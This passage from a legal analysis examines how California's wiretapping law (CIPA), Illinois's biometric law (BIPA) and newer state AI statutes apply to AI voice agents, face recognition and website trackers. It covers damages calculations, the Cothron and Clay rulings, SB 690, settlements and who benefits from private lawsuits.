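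*Vita* passes that test because looking up a doctor on a public website differs from talking to one, and the difference matters under a law about secretly overhearing people. The tentative ruling in *Variety Media* passes too, because a pen register records where a message is going. Chhabria's timing rule fails because a company learns exactly the same things whether it copies a message on the way or on arrival, and the sender loses just as much privacy. He accepted the odd result because he believed the words "in transit" required it, and he asked the legislature to replace them.

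Standing requirements tend to remove claims over trivial information, but they exist because federal judges have limited power. They don't carry out the purpose of California's legislators, who chose to let people sue without proving actual damages. It is also unclear how much they reduce the number of suits when plaintiffs can file the same complaint in a state court.

Refusing to certify a class does not change what CIPA forbids. The company may still have broken the law, and each person may still claim $5,000. In most consumer cases, a refusal would end the matter because few people would sue alone over a few dollars, but $5,000 is enough to make individual demand letters worthwhile. Refusing classes could therefore leave small businesses facing repeat plaintiffs like Shah, while large companies escape the class claims that threaten them most.

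Judges can restrict repeat plaintiffs without changing what the law means for anyone else. In July 2026 a federal court in California declared Shah a vexatious litigant, a person who abuses the courts with repeated suits, and barred him from filing new CIPA claims without its permission. An order like that does not affect Taylor's claim against ConverseNow. A strict timing rule might defeat that claim if a vendor could avoid section 631 by having its AI receive each sentence a fraction of a second after the restaurant did.

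## How large can the damages grow, and what have legislatures done about it?

Judges who narrow these laws are often reacting to the sums at stake. Suppose that an AI voice agent answers the phones for a restaurant chain in California and records 10,000 customers without their consent. At CIPA's $5,000 per violation, if each customer phoned once, the class could claim:

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

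If each customer phoned three times and the judge counted every call as a violation, the claim would be $150 million, however little the chain had earned from the orders.

The same 10,000 people, with one violation each, would have claims of very different sizes under the other laws.

| Law | Sum per person | Total for 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Wiretap Act | $10,000 | $100 million |
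| CIPA | $5,000 | $50 million |
| BIPA, intentional or reckless violation | $5,000 | $50 million |
| VPPA | $2,500 | $25 million |
| BIPA, negligent violation | $1,000 | $10 million |
| Massachusetts lie detector statute | $500 | $5 million |

The federal wiretapping law allows the largest damages, but one party's consent usually defeats the claim. Under all of these laws, total damages grow with the number of people affected. Under BIPA, they also used to grow with the number of times a company took the same person's biometric measurements.

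### A worker who scans a finger four times a day

A worker who scans a finger when arriving, at the start and end of lunch, and when leaving makes four scans a day, or 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. People have five years to sue under BIPA, so one worker could bring a claim over 5,000 scans.

| Claim | Counted per scan | Counted per person |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, negligent violation | $5 million | $1,000 |
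| One worker, intentional or reckless violation | $25 million | $5,000 |
| 200 workers, negligent violation | $1 billion | $200,000 |
| 200 workers, intentional or reckless violation | $5 billion | $1 million |

The Illinois Supreme Court adopted the per-scan count in *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), a dispute about a filing deadline. Latrina Cothron scanned her fingerprint to use the computer system at White Castle, a hamburger chain. The company argued that she had sued years too late because a claim arose only at the first scan. The court held that a claim arises "with every scan or transmission", as the Seventh Circuit recounts in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026). Her recent scans were therefore within the time limit. White Castle warned that damages for the whole class could exceed $17 billion.

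The Illinois court replied that the legislature should deal with excessive damages, and invited it to make its intentions clear. BIPA provides that a successful plaintiff "may recover" the fixed sums, which the court took to mean that damages are discretionary. It suggested that a trial judge could therefore reduce an award to an amount that would deter future violations "without destroying defendant's business".

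That remark was little comfort to a company deciding whether to settle, because the company could not know in advance how much a judge would reduce the damages. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* says plaintiffs' lawyers used the threat of "annihilative damages" to inflate their demands. The firm defends companies and so has an interest in saying this, but the size of the potential damages makes it easy to believe.

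### One recovery per person

Illinois amended BIPA on 2 August 2024, less than eighteen months after *Cothron*. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits "a single violation", and the person is entitled to "at most, one recovery". A second clause applies the same limit to disclosing the data. The worker with 5,000 scans could now claim $1,000 or $5,000 for the collection, and perhaps the same amount again if the employer also shared the fingerprint with a payroll company without consent.

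A company whose AI notetaker measured a woman's voice in fifty meetings would likewise owe her damages only once for collecting it. The limit might not cover a face scan by the same product, because that is a different identifier. The limit also does not reduce the number of people who can claim. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) puts Apple's exposure in a class action over its Photos app at up to $32.5 billion. At $5,000 each, that would mean 6.5 million people, or about half the population of Illinois.

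The legislature did not say whether the limit applied to lawsuits already under way. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, had sued the railroad company Union Pacific, alleging that it made him scan his fingerprints about 1,500 times at its sites. If each scan counted separately, he alone could claim $7.5 million. The Seventh Circuit heard the company's appeal on 12 February 2026, together with two others on the same question. One judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

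The label mattered because Illinois courts apply a procedural change to pending cases but a substantive one only to later cases, unless the legislature specifies otherwise. On 1 April the Seventh Circuit held that the change was procedural and covered pending cases. Its reasoning had four steps:

1. The Illinois Supreme Court treats changes to remedies, such as damages, as procedural.
2. The legislature put the amendment in the section on lawsuits and damages, and left the section on companies' duties as it was.
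3. The words "at most, one recovery" concern what a plaintiff can collect.
4. Damages were probably discretionary already, so the amendment took no guaranteed sum away from anyone.

The plaintiffs answered that the amendment made a substantive change by turning thousands of violations into one. The Seventh Circuit replied that *Cothron* had decided only when a claim arises, and had not interpreted the word "violation" in the damages section. This is the weakest part of the ruling, because the court acknowledged that the Illinois court had sometimes used "claim" and "violation" interchangeably. The argument based on where the legislature placed the amendment is stronger, since legislators who wanted to change companies' duties would have amended the section that contains them.

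The ruling is also a federal court's prediction about state law. Several Illinois trial courts had already ruled the other way, and Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that the state's appeals courts had not yet decided the question. A federal court can usually hear one person's state-law claim only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and Clay's claim is now worth $5,000 at most. The Seventh Circuit told the trial judges that they might have to reconsider whether they could hear the cases. If Clay ended up in state court, the judge there could disagree with the Seventh Circuit's ruling. Even so, experts expect the decision to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

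### How California's SB 690 shrank

California's legislature faced a different kind of claim, that website tracking code is a pen register because it sends a visitor's IP address to an outside company. Plaintiffs do not have to show that anyone read what they wrote, so lawyers can reuse almost the same complaint against any website with a tracker.

The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the industry group behind Senate Bill 690, gave legislators its count of 4,000 lawsuits and told them about a one-lawyer firm in Los Angeles that had pursued some 40 plumbing and heating companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in every case was another lawyer, and neither lawyer had been a customer. Settlement demands ranged from $20,000 to $5 billion. These figures come from the Alliance, but the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that plaintiffs' lawyers had exploited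 the pen register section "at scale".

The courts had made the problem worse by disagreeing. Most federal judges in California let pen register claims over websites go ahead, while most state trial judges dismissed them. A business with the same tracker could therefore face a large claim or none, depending on which court heard the case. Many businesses settled for a few thousand dollars rather than litigate.

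Senator Anna Caballero's first version of the bill exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's bans on wiretapping and recording as well as pen registers, in both criminal and civil cases. It took its definition from the state's general privacy law, which counts customer service and improving a company's own service among business purposes. An AI vendor that answered a restaurant's calls and trained its software on them could probably have claimed both purposes. The Senate passed this version 35–0.

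Privacy, civil liberties and immigrant rights groups opposed the exemption. A coalition of them warned that companies could spy on people "simply because a company wants to use their information to train AI". The coalition also cited a data broker for eight airlines that had sold customs officers access to travellers' flight records, and a report that the state's health insurance exchange had sent LinkedIn information on whether people were pregnant or blind. Both examples are very different from a small business's website, such as a plumber's. The committee's staff agreed that the exemption was too broad, because it was not limited to websites and could have protected almost any secret recording made for a commercial reason.

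Caballero agreed in the summer of 2026 to replace the bill's entire text. Under the new version, only the Attorney General can sue a private company over a pen register on a website or app. Both chambers passed it with no votes against on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law also applies to pending claims in suits filed during the two years before that date. Illinois's legislators had left the question of pending claims to the courts. California's law doesn't cover suits filed before 2025, so a company sued in December 2024 may have to keep defending a claim that the law has ended for a company sued a month later. The committee expected constitutional challenges to the retroactive provision and added a clause to save the rest of the law if a court strikes that provision down.

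Illinois limited what each person can collect without limiting who can sue. California took away people's right to sue over one kind of claim but kept the $5,000 in damages for all the others. Only the Attorney General can enforce the ban in those cases, and may not do so often. The sponsor itself said that the office had never used CIPA against online activity.

### What SB 690 leaves in place for AI

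SB 690 changes very little for companies that make AI systems. Software that transcribes a call, joins a meeting or reads a chat captures what people say, so claims over it fall under sections 631, 632 and 632.7, which the bill did not change, or under the Federal Wiretap Act, which a state bill cannot change. The main claims against ConverseNow, Google and Otter are as strong as they were before, and CIPA still lacks the limit of one recovery per person that BIPA now has. People can also still bring private pen register claims over equipment on ordinary telephone lines, because the amendment covers only websites and apps.

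The bill may also send more cases toward section 631. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report that plaintiffs' firms were already basing new complaints on section 631, on the federal wiretapping law and on fraud. They expect plaintiffs with pending pen register claims to rewrite them as wiretapping claims. Wiretapping claims are harder to bring, but the shift could still matter a great deal for AI companies, because lawyers will cite any section 631 ruling on website trackers in later cases over voice agents.

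Newsom wants the legislature to go further. In his signing message, which WilmerHale quotes, he called other parts of CIPA "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". Pan and colleagues, who defend companies, take him to mean the wiretapping section, and note that an effort to amend it stalled in 2025. A second attempt would meet stronger opposition than the pen register change did. The main argument for SB 690 was that the suits it ended involved no serious intrusion, which is much harder to say of a company that secretly listens to telephone calls.

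### The Flo Health verdict

Few cases under these laws have reached a jury. The most important one under CIPA concerned Flo, an app that tracks periods and pregnancy. New users had to answer survey questions, such as whether they wanted to get pregnant and when their last period had started, before they could use it. Flo had promised to keep such information private, but its app contained code from Meta, Google and the analytics company Flurry. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that the code sent Meta and Google information about users' periods and pregnancies.

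On 1 August 2025, the jury unanimously found that Meta had violated section 632 by eavesdropping on or recording users' communications without their consent. That September, Judge James Donato refused to overturn the verdict.

Plaintiffs in AI cases can use parts of this result. The judge let the users sue as a class because they had all seen the same promises and used the same code. He also held that they had suffered a real injury whether or not anyone later made the data anonymous. This could help plaintiffs suing AI companies that train on customers' conversations, which often say they remove identifying details first. But courts generally presume that internet messages are not confidential under section 632, because people know that such messages leave a record. Flo's promise of privacy rebutted that presumption. A chatbot user would need to point to a similar promise, while a telephone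 caller does not face the presumption.

The plaintiffs want Meta to pay $5,000 to every member of the California class, or $1 billion for every 200,000 members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). The judge, not the jury, decides the amount, and no award appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The reasoning in *Cothron* would help Meta less than it might expect, because CIPA has no equivalent of the phrase "may recover" and lets an injured person sue "for the greater of" $5,000 per violation and three times the actual damages. Meta's better argument may be constitutional. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case over unwanted marketing calls, the Ninth Circuit held that a total of fixed sums can be so large that it violates due process.

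### What people have been paid

The other three companies settled for a total of $59.5 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlements* lists $48 million from Google, $8 million from Flo and $3.5 million from Flurry. Each person's payment depends on how many people filed claims by 15 October 2026. The lawyers asked for $19 million, nearly a third of the fund. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that Donato said on 29 October he would approve the settlement but cut their fee request by 5%, saying they were "taking money out of consumers' pockets".

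Settlements under BIPA have paid people more, though still much less than the law's fixed sums.

| Case | Result | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, face recognition in photographs (BIPA) | $650 million settlement, approved 2021 | About $400 for each person who claimed |
| BNSF Railway, truck drivers' fingerprints (BIPA) | $228 million after a 2022 jury verdict, later set aside; settled for $75 million | $5,000 under the verdict; about $1,600 before fees under the settlement |
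| White Castle, workers' fingerprints (BIPA) | $9.4 million settlement, 2024 | Just under $1,000 before fees |
| Clearview, scraped photographs (BIPA and other laws) | Stake worth about $51.75 million; appeals court set approval aside in 2026 | Nothing so far |
| Google, Flo and Flurry, period tracking (CIPA and other laws) | $59.5 million settlement | Depends on the number of claims |
| Meta, period tracking (CIPA) | Jury verdict for the plaintiffs, 2025 | Undecided; plaintiffs ask for $5,000 |

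White Castle, which had warned of more than $17 billion in damages, paid about 0.05% of that. In the railway case, the jury found one violation for each of about 45,600 drivers, and at $5,000 per violation the award came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge set the award aside because damages were discretionary and ordered a new trial on the amount. The parties settled before that trial.

Payments in CIPA cases seem to be much smaller. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, which campaigns against the suits, cited an analysis of 64 class actions related to health care, in which members recovered $17.67 on average while the lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case. The $17.67 figure may understate what claimants received if it counts people who never filed a claim. But small payments are to be expected when a company divides a limited sum among a very large class, since each additional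 member raises the theoretical claim by $5,000 without increasing the money the company has to pay it.

### Why most cases settle before anyone decides whether the law applies

If the restaurant chain's lawyers think it has a 90% chance of defeating the $50 million claim, its average loss from going to trial is still $5 million, before legal costs. If losing would also bankrupt the company, it has reason to pay even more than that to avoid the risk. A $3 million settlement would be a bargain for the company, although each caller would get less than $300. The callers' lawyers also have good reason to accept, because they are usually paid only if they recover something and would have a 90% chance of getting nothing at trial.

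Small claims settle because a shop that receives a demand for a few thousand dollars would often spend more than that on a motion to dismiss, even if it won. The committee's staff thought that hasty settlements had encouraged lawyers to send more demand letters.

The rules on appeals add to the pressure to settle. A company can ask for an early appeal once a judge certifies a class, but appeals courts can refuse, as the Seventh Circuit did with Apple in 2026 and the Ninth Circuit did with Flo. The company must then either settle or go to trial over the full amount.

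Flo settled during the trial. The judge had just said that the plaintiffs seemed to have "an insurmountable problem" with their claim under California's medical privacy law, and had invited them to point to evidence that might save it. Flo still faced other claims, and the plaintiffs risked losing this one. Because of the settlement, the judge never decided whether a period tracker counts as a health care provider under that law, and the next plaintiff to sue a health app under it will have to argue the point again.

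Meta did not settle, but the jury's verdict against it decides only that case, as Bloomberg Law points out in *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping*. Grande (2025) reported in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions* that the company was preparing an appeal, which could lead the Ninth Circuit to decide whether section 632 covers code that passes an app user's answers to an outside company. Meta normally cannot appeal until the judge has set the damages.

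## Do the lawsuits fall where AI does harm?

A judge has signalled that Meta could owe up to $8 billion in the Flo Health case, CalMatters (2026) reported. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice, or a program that wrongly rejects a job applicant, may break no surveillance law at all. Four questions help to show how well one of these laws matches the harm that a technology does:

1. Does the law cover the harmful use?
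2. Does it leave a similar but harmless use alone?
3. Can people sue the company that is able to fix the problem?
4. Do companies change what they do because of it?

The answer depends on what counts as harm. The law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that courts define it too narrowly. They include anxiety, discrimination and lost control over personal choices as well as lost money. They add that a violation that harms each person only slightly can do great harm to society when it affects millions. On this view, a secret recording harms a caller even if nobody misuses it. But a definition this broad could make almost any data collection harmful. A workable limit is to count only uses that a reasonable person would object to if they found out. Most people would object to a stranger listening to their medical appointment, but few would mind a plumber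 counting visits to his website.

### Four uses compared

| Use | Harm the law covers | Harmless use it may also cover | Whom people can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret recording (CIPA) | A vendor keeps callers' words to train its AI without telling them | A customer has an app transcribe a call to her insurer so that she remembers the advice | The vendor and the business that uses it |
| Face databases (BIPA) | A company scans strangers' photographs so that its clients can identify them | A shopper tries on lipstick on screen, and the website deletes the scan | Private companies, but not the police |
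| Honesty scoring (Massachusetts lie detector law) | An employer rejects applicants whom software has judged dishonest | An employer that tests nobody leaves the required notice off its application form | The employer |
| Website analytics (CIPA's pen register section) | A data broker secretly tracks people's locations and sells them | A plumber counts visits to his website | From 2027, only the Attorney General can sue |

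CIPA's recording sections do fairly well on the first three questions. The vendor of a voice agent decides whether to train on calls, the restaurant decides what callers hear first, and a caller can sue both. A customer who records her insurer technically risks the same $5,000 as a company, but few lawyers would think her worth suing.

Staff of California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection distinguished routine pen register claims from more serious wiretapping and recording claims. In one of their examples of a strong wiretapping claim, Meta's apps on Android phones allegedly picked up identifiers that the web browser sent inside the phone, matched them to people's Meta accounts, and changed the technique over time to avoid detection. A federal judge let the claim go ahead in May 2026.

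The staff's distinction generally holds, but *Greenley v. Kochava*, the 2023 ruling that most later pen register plaintiffs rely on, is an exception. It concerned a data broker that allegedly collected people's locations through other companies' apps and sold the data. The staff expected that, without the private pen register claim, people could still use other laws against secret surveillance. But Section 631 would not help in a case like *Greenley*, because judges have held that location is not part of the "contents" of a communication. Plaintiffs could still sue under the state's computer-access law or for invasion of privacy, but those claims are harder to prove.

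Website advertising can also be more intrusive than it looks. The staff describe an auction that takes place while a page loads. An advertising company sends details of the visitor, which can include location and inferred health conditions, to dozens or even hundreds of bidders. Only one wins the space, but all of them receive the data. The pen register section is poorly suited to dealing with this system. A small business can remove the tracker from its website but can't control the auction, and it faces the same claim whether its software counts page views or sends visitors' details to hundreds of companies.

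BIPA clearly covers Clearview's search engine, but not its most dangerous use. Clearview now sells to government agencies, and BIPA does not bind state and local agencies, so someone the police arrest because of a false match cannot sue them under it. BIPA has also led to suits over projects meant to reduce harm, such as IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset. Yew and Xiang (2022), in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, examine other tensions between the law's definitions and how such software works.

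Massachusetts holds employers liable for honesty tests, which makes sense because employers choose what to measure. Its law does not cover software that scores a candidate's enthusiasm or "fit" from their face, although those scores depend on the same doubtful link between expressions and character.

### Harms that come after the recording

An employer could give every applicant full written notice, collect signatures, record the interviews and score them with software that marks down people with a certain accent. The employer would have complied with BIPA and wiretapped nobody, but some applicants would still have lost jobs unfairly.

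Wiretapping and biometric laws regulate how a company obtains information. Biased decisions happen later, when the company uses information it may have obtained lawfully. Consent therefore satisfies these laws without preventing the harm. The lie detector laws are a partial exception. They ban a kind of test even if the applicant agrees to it, but they cover only tests of honesty.

These laws are even less suited to unsafe advice. When a teenager asks a chatbot about suicide, the chatbot's maker is a party to the conversation, not an eavesdropper. The danger is in the reply, and wiretapping law does not regulate what one party says to another. The same is true of a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user into spending money. When a criminal clones a woman's voice to defraud her father, BIPA might give the woman a claim against a company that measured her voice, but it would give no claim to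 her father, who lost the money.

*How Existing Laws Apply to AI Chatbots for Kids and Teens* (2025), which the privacy group EPIC wrote with former government enforcers, lists self-harm, delusional thinking, emotional dependence, medical harm and manipulation among the problems young users have suffered. It recommends using children's privacy law and bans on unfair or deceptive business practices. The bans cover both what a company promises about its chatbot and how the chatbot behaves. The guide is mainly for government enforcers, not private plaintiffs. Families of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots have instead sued for negligence and defective design. Job applicants who say Workday's screening software rejected them unfairly rely on employment discrimination laws.

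Surveillance laws can still help indirectly, because a company that cannot lawfully collect face data cannot build a biased system for scoring faces. But a company can usually comply by getting people to sign consent forms, and then keep using the same biased system.

### Who sues, and who gets paid

Most people who have sued under BIPA were not complaining about AI. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a study for the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found 677 cases in state and federal records. About 88% were disputes over time clocks that scanned workers' fingerprints or other features. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) examined 909 cases filed in federal court between 2015 and September 2024. Workers brought 58% of them and consumers 42%. The share of worker cases is probably lower in the second study because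 it left out state courts, where most time-clock suits stay.

By their count, voiceprints featured in only 7% of the federal cases, but the number has risen since 2016 as people sued over chatbots, call centres and voice assistants. Among consumer suits, 84% involved face scans and 13% voiceprints. In Harger's smaller group of 121 consumer cases, many were over identity checks and 19% were over software for trying on products on screen. The Clearview litigation is therefore far from typical, even among suits over faces.

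Time clocks still matter. Fensom and colleagues suggest that workers sue more often than customers because workers may have little choice about scanning a finger, while customers can usually leave a feature switched off. That is a good reason to protect workers, but it is not much evidence of how well BIPA deals with AI.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of CIPA. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the business group behind California's SB 690, says that a handful of law firms filed 70% of the suits, and that one lawyer working alone filed 147 in less than a year. A supporter of SB 690 told Capitol Weekly (*SB 690 predation or privacy*) that pen register claims make up about a third of CIPA suits, while the committee's staff called them the bulk of the recent surge over website tracking. They may both be right if they are counting different groups of cases. Neither estimate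 shows how many suits concern AI.

Most of the money in the eight consumer settlements under BIPA that Harger studied was available to the class, because the settlements capped the lawyers' share at 30% on average. Harger found that people who claimed received $506 on average, while each law firm received $11.5 million per case. Comparing those figures directly is misleading, because one is a single person's payment and the other is the fee for representing thousands. If 100,000 people each received $506, they would receive $50.6 million in total.

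A better criticism is that few people file claims. Harger cites a median claim rate of 9% from court papers in another BIPA case, so most people whose rights a company violated get nothing. The *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Litigation Tracker*, kept by the privacy group Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, lists a $6.75 million settlement with the photo company Shutterfly for a class of 950,000. If everyone had claimed, each would have received about $7 before fees. Other settlements on the tracker come to between $163 and $570 per person. Bradley's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting a Biometric Class Action* (2022), by a law firm that advises companies, put the average at $440 across 15 settlements, less than half of the $1,000 that BIPA sets for a single negligent violation.

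The number of lawsuits also seems to depend on how much plaintiffs can recover. Illinois limited BIPA damages to one recovery per person in August 2024. The law firm Duane Morris counted 427 new BIPA class actions in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of about 65%, according to Legal Newsline. *2025 year in review biometric privacy litigation* (2025), a post on another law firm's blog, Privacy World, counted at least 100 in 2025. Employers are very unlikely to have abandoned fingerprint scanners that quickly, so the smaller damages are a more likely explanation than better behaviour. There may be other causes, since Ferrero (2025) notes in *Identifiable to Whom?* that the Illinois legislature, the Illinois Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit all sided with defendants between 2023 and 2024.

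### Did companies change what they do?

Clearview's conduct is the clearest evidence that one of these laws can work. In May 2020, while facing suits under BIPA, the company ended its contracts with Illinois customers other than law enforcement, hoping to avoid an injunction and large damages. Its 2022 settlement with the ACLU restricted sales to private customers nationwide. The lawsuits clearly caused these changes, since both concerned the same practice and the settlement required some of the changes.

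The evidence about Facebook is mixed. Its $650 million BIPA settlement, approved in early 2021, required the company to turn face recognition off by default and to delete class members' face templates unless they agreed to keep them. That November, Facebook shut the system down and deleted the templates of more than a billion people around the world. Pesenti (2021), explaining the decision for the company in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*, cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021) links the shutdown to the settlement by their timing. The suit very probably contributed, but a case about Illinois users cannot by itself explain a worldwide deletion, and the company was also under a 2019 Federal Trade Commission order that dealt with face recognition.

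The change did not last, either. Facebook kept DeepFace, the underlying software. In June 2026 Meta removed face recognition code called NameTag from the app that works with its smart glasses, one day after WIRED magazine reported on it. The app was on 50 million phones, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). In September people sued over the same project, claiming that Meta extracted biometric data from Facebook and Instagram photographs to develop it, according to *Meta sued over alleged facial recognition training for smart glasses* (Kimery, 2026). Meta responded to a single news story in a day, while the lawsuits over Facebook's photo tagging took about six years to settle. The story might have had less effect if Meta had not already paid so much in biometric cases.

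HireVue is a weak example because it dropped face analysis about a year before the BIPA suit against it and two years before Brendan Baker sued CVS. Those suits cannot have caused the change, though HireVue may have expected something like them. EPIC had also filed a complaint about it with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue said that facial data added little to its predictions once its language analysis had improved.

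Some companies withhold product features from Illinois. Harger reports that Google's Nest cameras do not offer residents the "familiar faces" feature, which tells owners who is at the door. The state's law is a convincing explanation, because the same camera has the feature in other states. Harger counts this as a loss for people in Illinois, but a visitor who never agreed to a face scan might consider it a success. Amazon's Ring left out Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon, when it launched a similar feature in December 2025. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Texas law, so the threat of private suits is not the only reason companies withhold such features.

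There is less evidence on new notices and contracts. Law firms have advised AI vendors on call announcements and training in direct response to rulings such as *Ambriz* and *Taylor*, but nobody appears to have counted how many companies have followed the advice.

A signed form may also change little for the person who signs it. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog asks in *BIPA* whether the act is the country's most important biometric privacy law. He criticises it for relying on informed consent, which gives people an "illusion of control", according to Biometric Update's *Compendium of biometric case studies with a focus on laws published*. A worker who signs a release on her first day keeps scanning her finger. BIPA did more in the Nest and Clearview examples because getting everyone's signature was impractical.

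### The argument over private lawsuits

Critics say these laws punish paperwork errors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *A Bad Match* objects that BIPA plaintiffs need to show only a breach of "highly technical provisions", and reports that BIPA suits nearly quadrupled in 2019, the year the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs don't have to prove further injury. Littler (2023), an employer-side law firm, argued that BIPA had cost employers heavily over "little to no harm" to their workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and retailers also backed Paramount's narrow reading of the VPPA.

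Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family runs a small solar installation company in California, learned by mail in May 2026 that someone was suing the company for over $35,000 because of its website. She told CalMatters that "you instantly feel like you've done something terribly wrong." Jim Monagle, a lawyer who has defended healthcare businesses, considered the suits worse than ambulance chasing because in an ambulance "at least" someone is hurt. A business in Loffgren's position has to pay a lawyer or a settlement even if no visitor would have minded the tracker on its website.

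Defenders reply that without private suits there would be almost no enforcement. According to an analysis for another Assembly committee, cited by CalMatters, the Attorney General's office lacks the staff to police every website in California. When Facebook shut down face recognition, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said the group had raised the problem more than ten years earlier, and called for a regulator that looks into such issues "day in and day out". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, accepted that the final version of SB 690 was much narrower than the first but told CalMatters that "I really just hate to take away anybody's right to sue". In KPBS's *Waves of lawsuits and internet tracking* (2026), the privacy advocate Tracy Rosenberg cites the Flo case, in which women could sue over their menstrual data because CIPA gave them that right.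 She accepts that small businesses face predatory suits.

Citron and Solove argue that a plaintiff should have to prove harm when a lawsuit is meant to compensate her, but not when it is meant to deter companies. The committee's staff similarly write that requiring proof of harm would weaken CIPA, because harm such as identity theft often happens long after the violation. But they add that if the law doesn't require that proof, it should forbid only conduct that is itself a substantial intrusion. This is a better answer than either side's. The critics are right that a $5,000 claim over an IP address is excessive, but that is a reason to redefine the violation, as California has in effect done for private pen register suits, rather than to make a patient prove what she lost when software secretly recorded her.

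CalMatters also looked at who paid for the campaign against CIPA. Andrew Kingman, a privacy lawyer and lobbyist, founded the Alliance for Legal Fairness in 2024 to reform the law, and the group spent more than $234,000 on the bill in two quarters of 2026. Kingman is also general counsel of a coalition whose backers include Amazon, Meta and Google. The Alliance searched court records for small-business owners and recruited them to testify. Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports said that large technology companies use "smaller organizations as the mouthpiece" because their own names might be too toxic. Kingman declined to comment on the record on the allegation.

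The owners' complaints were real, whoever recruited them. But the large companies had much more to gain from the first version of the bill, which would have exempted most commercial wiretapping and recording. Chipotle, which CalMatters says spent money on lobbying in Sacramento while the bill was pending, uses an AI agent to answer its telephones, according to the suit against SoundHound. The final version left wiretapping and recording claims in place, and groups including Ultraviolet and the Tech Oversight Project dropped their opposition. It still protects Meta and Google from private pen register suits as fully as it protects a solar company. If legislators had wanted to help only small firms, they could have set a revenue limit, as they did in the state's general privacy law.

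### Laws written for AI

Legislators can write broad rules, as California did for wiretapping, or they can name a technology. In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the law professor Paul Ohm argued for naming the technology, because such a law eventually goes out of date and legislators must then decide whether the next technology deserves the same treatment. Orin Kerr, also a law professor, wrote about police searches in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004). He thought legislatures were better suited than courts to make rules for changing technology, because they can gather evidence and amend their rules quickly.

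Judge Chhabria's plea for a new CIPA is consistent with both arguments, but somebody has to persuade the legislature to act. Companies that dislike the results of a broad law have lobbyists to ask for a change, but a narrow law leaves the asking to the public, and callers who do not know that an AI vendor is listening will not ask for one. Illinois amended BIPA soon after *Cothron*, but California has yet to update section 631.

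States have recently begun to pass laws about particular uses of AI:

| Law | What it regulates | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act (in force 2020) | Employers must explain AI analysis of video interviews and get consent | The act gives applicants no express right to sue |
| New York's AI companion law (in force 2025) | Companion chatbots must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and tell users that they are not human | Attorney General |
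| California's SB 243 (in force 2026) | Similar duties for companion chatbots, with extra protection for children | Anyone injured by a violation, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if greater |
| Illinois's HB 3773 (in force 2026) | Employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and must disclose its use | Workers and applicants, starting with a complaint to a state agency |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (in force 2026) | Bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully | Attorney General |

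Most of these laws cover what an AI system does to people after it has their information. A job applicant rejected by biased software could use the 2026 Illinois law even if she had signed every consent form. A parent could rely on SB 243 if a companion chatbot had no procedure for dealing with a suicidal child. The old surveillance laws offer no comparable protection in either case. The Illinois interview law is closer to BIPA because it requires notice and consent but does not require the analysis to be accurate.

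Individuals have less power to enforce the new laws than the old ones. Two of the five new laws leave enforcement to an attorney general. SB 243 lets people sue, but only if the violation injured them, which is likely to be a stricter requirement than CIPA's. That should prevent a wave of suits over missing notices like the one in Massachusetts. It could also make SB 243 hard to use, because a family may struggle to prove that a missing procedure caused a child's injury.

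The new laws also leave out much of what the old ones cover. SB 243 excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not apply to the automated voice that took Eliza Taylor's pizza order. Her claim against ConverseNow still depends on the 1967 law.
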